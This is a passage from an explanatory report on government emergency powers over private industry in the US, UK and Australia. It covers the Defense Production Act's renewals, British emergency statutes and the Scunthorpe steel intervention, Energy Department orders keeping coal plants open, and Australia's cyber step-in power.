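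This view leaves out most rated orders. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, and nearly all of them go through without a dispute or a news report. For an arms manufacturer, a rating is a routine instruction about which job to do first. The California order was also more than a threat, because it required suppliers to keep delivering to a customer they no longer trusted.

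A threat to use the Act is also less credible when officials don't know how to carry it out. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2008 that agencies other than the Defense Department had made little use of rated orders and generally lacked policies and guidance for placing them. Executives who knew this had less reason to fear an order from those agencies.

The Act seems to work best when a company can already make what the government wants and the dispute is over who gets it first or who takes the financial risk. It is slower to create new capacity. Schadlow (2025) concludes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the Act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but has a mixed record of strengthening the defense industry over time.

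### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11. Congress had renewed it in 2018 until September 30, 2025, then let it lapse for six weeks. A government funding law that President Trump signed on November 12 revived the powers until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The annual defense law passed in December 2025 then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

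In September 2026 the U.S. Congress extended the Act again, to December 11, the same deadline as the federal budget. It did so in a one-sentence clause of another temporary funding law, which changed nothing else in the Act. The Senate passed the funding law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so the short extension did not reflect much opposition to the funding law as a whole.

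Four sections never expire: the ban on price and wage controls without approval from Congress, the protection from liability (section 707), the rules for voluntary agreements and the government's power to review foreign investments. During a lapse, a company could still rely on section 707 for orders it had already obeyed, but officials could not issue new orders under Title I. The military has a partial substitute in the 1948 draft law, which it used when the Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Civilian agencies have no equally general alternative for goods such as gas or ventilators.

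Congress was also considering a longer renewal. The Defense Production Act Modernization Act would extend the law by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the bill would also stop a president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year. The president could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defense required it, but could not delegate that report. In June a member proposed adding the same limit to the annual defense bill.

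With less than two weeks to go, Congress had not passed the remaining budget bills or another temporary funding law. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that members expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Continued funding alone would not preserve the expiring powers, because Congress would also have to extend the Act's expiry date.

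## British emergency powers from 1920 to 2026

The House of Lords' 1920 ruling limiting the royal prerogative arose from a dispute over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London. In May 1916 the War Office took over the building as a headquarters for the Royal Flying Corps. It offered the owners only what a war losses commission might choose to award, so they sued, claiming a legal right to payment.

The government relied on the prerogative, but the Defence Act 1842 already let the Crown take land for defense and required it to pay compensation. Lord Atkinson reasoned that it would be pointless for Parliament to set conditions if the Crown could avoid them by using an older power, so the prerogative is in abeyance while a statute covers the same subject. Wartime regulations had lifted "restrictions" on the use of the 1842 powers, but the judges held that a duty to pay was not a restriction. Lawyers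 who searched the public records had also found no case of the Crown taking land for defense without payment.

Several of the justices who ruled against President Truman in 1952 reasoned similarly about the procedures Congress had laid down. British owners are in a weaker position, however, because Parliament can take away a right to compensation after a court has recognized it.

In 1942, British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. No statute covered the destruction, so the Crown relied on the royal prerogative, and the Burmah Oil Company and its associates claimed compensation. In 1964 the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the destruction had been lawful but that the Crown had to pay for it. The majority thought that the public should bear the cost of property sacrificed for everyone's benefit, except where the damage happened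 in the fighting itself. Parliament overrode the decision with the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively abolished the common law right to compensation for property the Crown lawfully destroyed in war.

The War Damage Act 1965 reversed the decision. It abolished any common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during or in expectation of war. It applied to past and future events, and it required the courts to dismiss pending claims. Congress could not have canceled Pewee Coal's award in this way, because that award rested on the Constitution. But the 1965 Act covers only damage and destruction. An owner whose building the Crown occupies can still rely on the De Keyser ruling if a statute provides for payment.

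### The Emergency Powers Act 1920 and strikes

Parliament passed the Emergency Powers Act in October 1920, during a national coal strike. The king could proclaim an emergency if anyone took or threatened action likely to deprive a substantial part of the community of the essentials of life by interfering with food, water, fuel, light or transport. A proclamation lasted up to a month, and the government could issue another. Ministers could then make regulations, which lapsed after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament voted to continue them. The regulations could not impose military or industrial conscription or make it a crime to strike.

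Governments proclaimed twelve emergencies under the Act between 1921 and 1973, all connected with industrial disputes. The largest was the general strike of May 1926. Ministers could take possession of land, vehicles and supplies, but they could not order the strikers back to work, so they had to find replacements. Sailors helped to run London's power stations, and volunteers drove trucks and buses. But on the railways, volunteers managed only a small fraction of the normal traffic. The general strike ended after nine days, but the coal miners stayed out for months, and the government renewed the emergency each month until the end of the year.

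Parliament amended the law in 1964 so that natural disasters could also justify proclaiming an emergency. The amending Act, reproduced in Legislationline's *Emergency Powers Act of United Kingdom (1964)* (1964), also made permanent a wartime rule that let the armed forces do urgent work of national importance. Ministers used that rule, which required no proclamation, to have soldiers fight fires during the 1977 firefighters' strike. No government proclaimed an emergency after 1973.

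### Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004

The fuel protests and floods of 2000 and the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 persuaded the government that it needed a broader law. Part 1 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires councils, emergency services and other local bodies to plan for emergencies. Part 2 replaced the 1920 Act with what Bolton Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 short guide* describes as a modern framework for special legislative measures. In practice, this means ministers can make temporary law before Parliament has voted on it.

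Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare counts only if it involves death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of transport, communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. Part 2 requires a threat to the whole country, one of its four parts or a region, whereas under Part 1 the threat need only concern "a place in the United Kingdom."

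Section 20 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows the king, acting on ministers' advice, to make emergency regulations by Order in Council. A senior minister may make the regulations alone only if arranging an Order would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must begin with a written statement that describes the emergency and declares that the legal tests are met, that the provisions are appropriate, that their effect is in due proportion to the emergency, and that they are compatible with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

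Section 21 sets three conditions for making emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need must be urgent. If another law covers the problem, ministers can meet the necessity condition by showing that relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

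Once ministers meet these conditions, section 22 lets them do almost anything that an Act of Parliament or the prerogative could do. They can requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation," ban travel and gatherings, deploy the armed forces, change other statutes, and require a person or body to perform a function.

Section 23 contains most of the limits. Regulations cannot impose military service, prohibit strikes or other industrial action, create an offense punishable by more than three months in prison, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself. The 1920 Act also banned industrial conscription, but the 2004 Act does not. Ministers could therefore probably order an engineer to keep working, although they could not stop that engineer from joining a strike. The Convention prohibits forced labor but exempts service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being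 of the community.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and the Houses can amend or cancel them. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must be recalled. Even approved regulations expire 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers can make new regulations, but these must satisfy every test again. Judges can strike the regulations down for breaching Convention rights, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

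### A worked example: a failing water control center

Suppose a contractor runs the control center for a water company serving 900,000 people in the north of England. The center controls the pumps, valves and chlorine dose for the whole region. The contractor runs out of money and its staff begin to leave. The reservoirs hold enough treated water for 36 hours. Ministers want regulations that let officials take possession of the center, use its software and login credentials, and require the remaining staff to keep it running.

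The failure would easily meet the definition of an emergency because it would disrupt a water supply, could make people ill, and would affect most of a region. A failure of the contractor's billing system would not qualify, however much money it cost.

Necessity is harder to show, because ministers already have powers over water companies. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, they can give a company directions in a civil emergency or ask the High Court to appoint a special administrator, who maintains the water supply while the company's finances are resolved. If the water company ran its own control center, a direction might be enough. Here a separate contractor runs it, and those powers apply to the water company, so ministers could reasonably argue that the existing law might not be effective enough. The reservoir level would establish urgency.

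They would next have to decide who makes the regulations. The environment secretary could not act alone if the king and a few privy councillors could approve an Order that evening. If they could not meet until the next afternoon, the secretary would have a good case for signing the regulations at once and would have to say so in the opening statement.

Officials could take only what was proportionate to the danger. Taking possession of the control center and its systems would meet that test, but confiscating the contractor's unrelated businesses would not. The regulations could legally omit compensation, but a court applying the Convention would be more likely to accept a temporary takeover if the government paid a fair rent, so ministers would be wise to offer rent.

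If the minister signed the regulations on June 1 and put them before Parliament on June 2, they would lapse at the end of June 8 unless both Houses had approved them. With approval, they would last until the end of June 30. Ministers who still needed the center in July would have to make new regulations and show that an urgent need still existed. That would be difficult if they had not tried to find another operator in June.

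The government could take over the building and get the passwords within hours, but it would still need people who knew which valves stuck and which alarms they could safely ignore. The threat of three months in prison might keep some of the contractor's staff at work, but it would not bring back a controller who had already moved abroad, and ministers could not use Part 2 to stop a strike.

### Why ministers did not use Part 2 in the pandemic

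Covid-19 plainly met the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and many lawyers expected the government to use the Act in March 2020. Ministers instead made the lockdown regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. For other powers they relied on the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in less than a week.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act. This reasoning fits the Act's conditions of necessity and urgency, since a government with time to pass a bill does not need to make temporary law. It is less convincing as a reading of the Act's definition of an emergency, which allows an emergency to last for months.

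The 2004 Act would also have been inconvenient because ministers would have had to remake the regulations every 30 days and win a vote in both Houses within a week of presenting each set. The first English lockdown, imposed under the 1984 Act, began on March 26, 2020, and the Commons did not debate the regulations until May 4. A Commons committee later argued that ministers could have used Part 2 of the 2004 Act as a stopgap while Parliament examined a bill properly.

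No government had used Part 2 before the pandemic, and none appears to have used it since, so the courts have never had to rule on how strictly its tests apply.

### What ministers ordered at Scunthorpe

When the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe nearly shut down in spring 2025, ministers again chose to pass a new law. On March 24 they offered Jingye, British Steel's owner, £500 million toward replacing the furnaces with electric ones. Jingye rejected the offer the next day and said it would consult its workers on closing the furnaces. It reported losses of £700,000 a day, which it blamed on market conditions, tariffs and high environmental costs. On March 28 officials advised ministers that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and that they should focus on helping the town. The business department told the National Audit Office that it had neither the budget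 nor the legal power to intervene at that point.

Ministers changed their approach after learning that ore shipments were being canceled. They offered to buy the raw materials, but meetings with Jingye on April 9 and 10 ended without agreement. Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on April 12, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, sent British Steel his first instructions the same day, requiring it to keep the furnaces running, report daily and admit officials to the site. Reynolds had to overrule the usual spending controls because his department's senior official had no time to assess whether the intervention was feasible or good value for money.

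The directions could cover almost any management decision, but only to secure the continued and safe use of the equipment. Parliament also allowed ministers to stop the company from starting insolvency proceedings and to enter the premises by force. Parliament made it a crime for another company in the owner's group to deliberately obstruct a direction. Ministers may, but need not, set up a compensation scheme under the Act.

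By the end of January 2026 they had issued 17 instructions, covering the furnaces, safety, the workforce and money. Even a payment from the government required an instruction. After the Treasury had approved the transfer, officials instructed British Steel to accept the cash and wrote to tell Jingye that British Steel had accepted it.

### Who kept the furnaces running

Steelworkers and British managers kept the plant running. Two days after the Act passed, British Steel appointed Allan Bell, until then its commercial chief, as interim chief executive. The business department had only ten people on its site team. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that had managed British Steel during its insolvency in 2019, sent 26 advisers at first and had about 15 there by January 2026. They helped with cash forecasts and reporting but made no management decisions.

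At Scunthorpe, ministers removed the owner's representatives and kept the people who knew the plant. The managers there wanted the intervention, whereas the Roosevelt administration's main opponent at Montgomery Ward was the chairman who ran the company. Charlotte Brumpton-Childs, a union official and former Scunthorpe steelworker, told the Public Accounts Committee that unions and British managers had worked together to convince ministers that closure was imminent (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Before the takeover, they had been tracking ships carrying iron ore to see whether any had turned back.

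The first cargo the government had secured reached the nearby port of Immingham on April 15. A week later British Steel said both furnaces would keep operating, and it dropped the plan for layoffs. It identified 203 critical jobs to fill, and by the end of January 2026 its permanent workforce had risen from 3,683 to 4,052. Some former employees came back, and the company took on more than 50 apprentices after several years of hiring none.

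The equipment was harder to fix. In the first months of 2025 British Steel recorded 9.83 safety incidents per million hours worked, compared with a world industry average of 5.54. In May an eruption of molten steel injured a worker. In December unrelated faults stopped production at both furnaces for long periods.

Jingye had no say in daily operations, but it still held its shares. The government wanted a private partner to help rebuild the works and could not easily sell a stake in a company it did not own. British Steel told the National Audit Office that the unclear ownership was unsettling customers, suppliers and staff. By the end of January 2026, the government had given the company £359 million, of which £209 million went on raw materials and only about £1 million on investment.

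### The cost and the position in late 2026

By June 18, 2026 the government had provided £555 million for British Steel's running costs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). Spending continued at about £1.3 million a day. At that rate the total would pass £750 million by early December, excluding the cost of advisers, new furnaces and any compensation.

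Officials had estimated in January 2025 that closure could, in a reasonable worst case, cost the local economy £802 million in lost output over five years and eliminate 10,000 jobs. They thought £253 million of public money could reduce the lost output to about £302 million. By June 2026 the government had spent more than twice that £253 million, and British Steel was still losing money. But the estimate covers only the local economy, so it leaves out the value to the railways and to national security of being able to make steel from ore, which was much of the reason for intervening.

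Ministers turned to nationalization after talks with Jingye about a sale on commercial terms failed. Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* records that the Commons was told on July 14 that ministers had made no final decision to use the new powers, but ministers used them within two days. The Lords had amended the bill to require the independent valuer to consider environmental and safety liabilities, which could reduce what Jingye receives. The Commons had earlier voted 251 to 145 against requiring the minister to report on such potential costs to the state before a takeover, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*.

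Jingye says it invested more than £1.2 billion in British Steel. On August 25 it again demanded compensation for all its losses and accused the government of neglecting its obligations under international law (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*). The minister Blair McDougall had said in July that the government would appoint the valuer in the autumn.

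In September the Public Accounts Committee concluded that the government had gained time but had no credible plan for making the company sustainable. Officials could not give even a rough estimate of the final cost. Ministers had nationalized the company but still had to decide what kind of steelworks they wanted.

### A law for one plant and a law for every emergency

The 2025 Act applies to any steelmaker with equipment in England, but Parliament wrote it for the Scunthorpe steelworks. It has fewer limits than the general power in the Civil Contingencies Act.

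| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security | Steelmaking equipment in England that is idle or at risk of falling idle |
| Main tests | Necessity, urgency and proportionality, with a written declaration | The minister considers continued use to be in the public interest |
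| Vote in Parliament | Both Houses must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them | None on individual directions |
| Duration | 30 days, with renewal possible | No end date |
| Longest prison term | Three months | Two years |
| Strikes | Regulations cannot prohibit them | No provision |
| Compensation | Optional | Optional |

Ministers would have struggled to use Part 2 at Scunthorpe. Unemployment is not on the list of harms. Letting the furnaces cool could have damaged them, and a shortage of rails might eventually have disrupted transport, but neither looks much like serious damage to human welfare across a region. Because of the 30-day limit, ministers would also have needed 16 sets of regulations to cover the period from April 2025 until nationalization, and each time they would have had to show that the need was still urgent.

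A special law avoided these problems because its terms fitted the case. Parliament also consented to it from the start. Brumpton-Childs thought its wording made it acceptable to members of every party, though she would have liked nationalization to follow within weeks.

The drawback was weak scrutiny. Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* points out that the text did not change between its introduction and enactment, and criticizes the Act for letting ministers in effect make law through directions that Parliament never examines. Two Conservative peers proposed letting ministers give notices only during the first year, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill*, but the Act contains no such limit. A one-year limit would have been a reasonable compromise, because it would have left plenty of time to steady the plant and forced ministers to return to Parliament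 in April 2026, when they were still negotiating with Jingye.

Ministers promised to repeal the Act as soon as they could. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it would repeal the Act, calling it temporary and increasingly unsustainable, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). By then the Act had been in force for 13 months.

The haste may have been partly avoidable, since officials had considered emergency legislation as early as October 2024. They could have drafted a bill then and asked a few senior members of Parliament to examine it in private. Publishing the bill would have been riskier, because Jingye might have closed the furnaces before it became law.

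Passing a law in a day also works only if the emergency leaves enough time. Parliament was on its Easter break when ministers recalled it, and the furnaces had enough ore to keep running until the law passed. If a water system had only a few hours' supply left, ministers would need a power that already existed. Parliament has created standing powers for some industries, including powers over the security of communications networks, and was able to debate them at a normal pace. It had created none for steel because nobody had expected to need them.

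## Orders to power grids and communications networks, 1934 to 2026

Unlike British ministers, who had no standing power over steelworks in 2025, American officials have had standing emergency powers over communications and electricity since the 1930s. Congress wrote these powers with broadcasters and local utilities in mind. The Energy Department now uses the electricity power to keep old coal plants open and to call on generators at data centers. Lawyers disagree about whether the communications power extends to the internet.

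### Radio and wires under section 706

The president's emergency power over communications networks comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces it to the Radio Act of 1912, which President Wilson used to take control of radio stations in 1917. Section 706 did not originally let the president take over telephone and telegraph lines, and the power Congress granted in 1918 had lasted only for World War I. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended a bill to add that power in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941). The bill became law in January 1942.

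Section 706 still lets a president act against radio stations in more situations than against wire facilities. He can act against radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, or to preserve American neutrality. He can act against wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. In both cases, he must consider the action necessary for national security or defense. After a hurricane, a president could therefore in principle close a mobile phone mast, which is a radio station, but not a fiber-optic cable, which is probably a wire facility.

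After making the proclamation, the president can suspend federal communications rules, close a station and remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it. The power over wires ends six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can also end it sooner by passing a resolution that the president does not sign, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against such resolutions makes it doubtful that one would bind the president. The power over radio has no fixed end date.

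The government must pay for stations it uses or controls. An owner who thinks the president's figure is too low receives 75 percent of it up front and can sue for more. The section does not mention payment for a station that the president closes, so its owner would probably have to seek compensation under the Constitution. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $5,000, but anyone who disobeys to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

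Presidents have rarely invoked the section, and JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) leaves open whether they ever have. Roosevelt did, issuing orders for radio in December 1941 and for wires the following March, but the companies kept running their own networks. According to Reason, he had wanted the government to take over one of the national broadcasting networks, but it never did. In 1951 Congress extended the section to devices that enemy bombers might use for navigation, and for the next twelve years the government planned to silence most stations during an attack.

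### The 2010 argument over an internet shutdown

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Opponents called it an internet "kill switch." The sponsors replied that the president already had something close to one under section 706, which let him close any facility for wire communication. They said their bill would give him more precise options.

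The Communications Act of 1934 defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection, including the related equipment and services. That plausibly covers a broadband company's lines and switches. But when Congress extended the president's emergency power to wire communication in 1942, it was thinking about telephone and telegraph companies, and a power to close any particular facility is not obviously a power to close all of them at once. A judge would also have to consider the free speech of everyone who lost service. After the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, some judges would probably want clearer statutory language before allowing a shutdown of the whole internet, though they would find it harder to object to closing a single exchange.

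Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access in January 2011. The senators reintroduced their bill the next month with a clause denying the president any authority to shut down the internet, under section 706 or otherwise. Congress did not pass it, and no court has decided whether the president has that authority.

Egyptian officials only had to instruct a handful of providers to shut down the country's internet. The American internet consists of thousands of separately managed networks, so a president would need many companies to carry out a shutdown order. Even so, closing a network would be much easier than running one, as the Navy's experience with radio in 1917 suggests.

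### Emergency orders to power companies

Officials have used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, far more often. The energy secretary can invoke it during a war, or after finding that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, fuel or water, or "other causes." The secretary can then order almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). Under federal regulations, these orders can apply to any company, public agency or cooperative that owns or operates generation, transmission or distribution facilities (eCFR).

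Under the neighboring provision on ordinary connections between utilities, regulators cannot make a utility enlarge its power plants, or make it sell electricity if this would harm service to its own customers. The U.S. Congress put neither restriction in the emergency provision.

In 2015, Congress allowed emergency orders to the power grid to override environmental rules and, for the first time, limited how long some of them could last. An order that may conflict with those rules lasts at most 90 days, but the energy secretary can renew it for as long as he considers it necessary. Other orders still have no fixed limit.

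One compilation lists 29 uses of this authority before 2000, 22 of them connected with World War II. From 2000 to October 1, 2026, the Energy Department issued orders in response to 39 events, 23 of which were storms, heat waves or other severe weather. Many of the orders granted requests from utilities or grid operators. In September 2023, for example, the department let 17 generating units in Texas exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. The operators wanted to run the units but needed legal permission.

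Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015 to deal with grid emergencies. The president must first declare in writing that a grid security emergency exists or is imminent. A cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or direct physical attack qualifies only if it seriously affects the reliability of critical electrical equipment. The energy secretary may then order any owner, operator or user of that equipment to take whatever measures the secretary judges necessary. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president confirms in writing that the emergency or the need for the measures continues.

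Section 215A is better suited to a fast-moving cyberattack, because the secretary can issue orders without notice and can give company staff temporary access to classified information about the threat. The section does not let federal officials operate a utility's equipment themselves. No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how well utilities would carry out detailed technical orders from the secretary.

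### Keeping Campbell and Eddystone open

In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began using section 202(c) to stop owners from closing power plants. J.H. Campbell, a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in western Michigan that began operating in 1962, was due to close on May 31. *Cost of the Campbell* (Leach, 2026) reports that its owner, Consumers Energy, expected its state-approved plan to save customers about $600 million by 2040. Eight days before the planned closure, Wright ordered the company to keep the plant available. His department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) repeats his finding that parts of the Midwest faced an emergency because they were short of electricity and generating plants.

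On May 30 he issued a similar order for two units at the Eddystone station in Pennsylvania, which can burn gas or oil and were due to close the next day. The regional grid operators had approved both closures without finding that either would endanger the electricity supply, and neither appears to have asked for Wright's help. By June 2026 he had also blocked the closure of two coal plants in Indiana and others in Washington, Colorado and Florida.

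The Eddystone orders require the plant to stay available, but they also require the grid operator to use economic dispatch, which means running the cheapest available plants first. An expensive old unit may therefore stand idle for long periods, but its owner must still keep its workers, maintain its equipment and have fuel ready.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not need to supply operators for the Campbell and Eddystone power plants because the owners obeyed his orders and the staff were still there. At Craig Station in Colorado, however, a valve failure on December 19, 2025 stopped a coal unit that the owners planned to close at the end of the month. Wright ordered them on December 30 to keep it available, so they had to arrange repairs to a unit they no longer wanted. Two of the owners argued that the order had taken their property without compensation.

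Wright has renewed the Campbell and Eddystone orders roughly every 90 days. The Department of Energy issued the latest Campbell order on November 13, 2026 (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026). It runs until February 12, 2027 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*, 2026). The latest Eddystone order runs until February 18 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic*, 2026).

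### What the Campbell orders cost

Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open by November 2026, according to Walton. Other figures vary widely, partly because some subtract the plant's income from electricity sales. In May 2026 a lawyer for the company put the net cost at $43 million, according to *What Is an Energy Emergency*. That month Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, put the cost to customers at $180 million, according to Allnutt's *'Weekend at Bernie's' coal plant costs ratepayers $180 million* (2026). The company's financial filings showed a cost of more than $248 million by June, or $642,000 a day, according to *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents some of the groups suing the department.

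Federal regulators let the regional grid operator spread the cost across utilities in much of the Midwest, so families in other states are helping to pay for a plant that its owner and home state had agreed to close. Sharing the cost probably made it easier for Consumers Energy to comply, much as the income guarantee did for the railroads in 1918.

### The appeals court ruling

Michigan and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. At a hearing in May 2026, government lawyers argued that only the administration could decide whether an energy emergency existed (Inside Climate News). They also argued that the administration did not have to wait for a blackout to act.

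In July 2025 the department forecast that electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centers. If plants closed as their owners had announced, demand would exceed supply for 817 hours in 2030, compared with about 8 hours a year at present. If none of them closed, the figure would still be about 270 hours. But the department acknowledged that grid operators would not let this happen, since they could refuse to connect new data centers until they had enough power. The forecast supports building and keeping power plants in general, but it gives little reason to think that Michigan would have run short of power in the summer of 2025 without this plant.

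On September 11, 2026, the court struck down the first Campbell order 3–0, as Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) reported in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. It held that section 202(c) covers grid risks that require an immediate response from the Energy Department in particular. A planned closure does not qualify, because the Federal Power Act leaves such planning to the states. The judges warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite "frequent federal interventions," according to Howland (2026) in *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

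The ruling is consistent with the department's own explanation, when it wrote its regulations in 1981, that a utility could seek help during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself."

The decision did not close the plant. The three-month order it struck down had expired in August 2025, more than a year earlier. The department could keep Campbell open by issuing new orders faster than opponents could defeat the old ones. *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that in November the department gave winter storms as a reason. A storm is closer than a planned closure to the immediate risk the judges had in mind, but an order covering most of a winter looks more like planning than a response to a particular storm.

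A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakens the department "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Consumer and environmental groups have challenged the Eddystone orders in the same court on similar grounds (Briseño, 2026, *DOE Accused Of Stretching Emergency Power For Pa. Plant*). In Congress, a Senate bill would let the department delay a closure only when the grid operator asked for help and nothing else would meet the emergency. A House bill would cover only emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months.

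### Generators at data centers

In January 2026, as a severe winter storm approached, Wright used section 202(c) in a new way, asking grid operators to prepare to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern*, 2026). These generators belong to electricity customers, who normally use them only when the grid fails. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup capacity (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid*, 2026).

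The first order, on January 24, went to ERCOT, which manages most of the Texas grid. ERCOT could direct data centers and other large customers to run their generators, but only as a last resort, during the highest level of grid alert or just before declaring it (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). At that level, a grid operator may have to cut off some customers in turn to prevent a wider collapse. If a data center using 100 megawatts switches to its own generators, it frees that much power for homes and hospitals, even though it sends none to the grid.

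The order excluded generators that served a critical need, including those at defense sites, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). Two days later, the department issued similar orders for the mid-Atlantic region and the Carolinas (Department of Energy, 2026). Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that many of these generators burn diesel and that the orders, which put grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules, could expose people nearby to dangerous fumes.

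Seven grid operators obtained such orders in January and February, and the department issued seven more during the summer. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much anyone had used the generators.

A grid operator may not be able to call on all 35 gigawatts in practice. It cannot start a customer's generator remotely unless the customer has arranged this in advance. Otherwise, it has to contact each site and rely on staff there to make the switch, and it may not have a complete list of sites. The legal position is also a little uncertain, because the orders are addressed to grid operators rather than data centers, and a data center company could argue that the regulations were written for utilities.

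The department has not yet ordered a generator to reduce its output or stop. The Congressional Research Service found no such order among those the department has published, although the wording of section 202(c) might allow one.

### Australia's step-in power over computers

Australian law allows officials to log in to a power company's control system and change it, which neither section 202(c) nor section 215A permits. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, including energy, water, communications, and data storage and processing. In December 2021 Parliament added three measures for serious cyberattacks, the last of which is a step-in power for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

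The home affairs minister can authorize any of the three only if the head of the Home Affairs department applies. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it affects or is likely to affect critical infrastructure. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security, and no other federal or state regulatory system that offers a practical and effective response.

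| Measure | Effect | Main additional tests | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information direction | A company must hand over information about the incident | The information is likely to help the response | Home affairs minister |
| Action direction | A company must do something, or stop doing it | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | Home affairs minister |
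| Intervention request | The Signals Directorate acts on the company's computers itself | The same tests, and an action direction would not be a practical and effective response | Home affairs minister, with the agreement of the prime minister and the defense minister |

Suppose ransomware is spreading through the control network of an electricity distributor, and the company will not say which substations it has reached. The minister could authorize an information direction to find out. If the company then refused to disconnect the infected computers, he could authorize an action direction requiring it to. Anyone who disobeyed that direction could go to prison for up to two years. If the company tried to comply but its only specialists were unavailable, the minister could ask the prime minister and the defense minister to agree to an intervention.

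Directorate staff could then enter the company's premises, with police help if necessary. They could analyze and alter computers, install or delete programs, restore data, and connect machines to the network or disconnect them. They could require the company's employees to help, but could not use the intervention to attack the hackers' own systems. Each authorization lasts up to 20 days. Before an action direction or an intervention, the minister must consult the company unless the delay would defeat the purpose.

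### The companies' objection

Technology companies opposed the step-in power while it was still a draft. Microsoft argued that companies were usually best placed to respond to attacks on their own systems. It said officials arriving in the middle of an attack would take too long to understand the systems and the consequences of each decision, and might make things worse in the meantime. Amazon Web Services, which rents computing capacity to other businesses, objected that the draft left too much uncertainty about when the government would step in.

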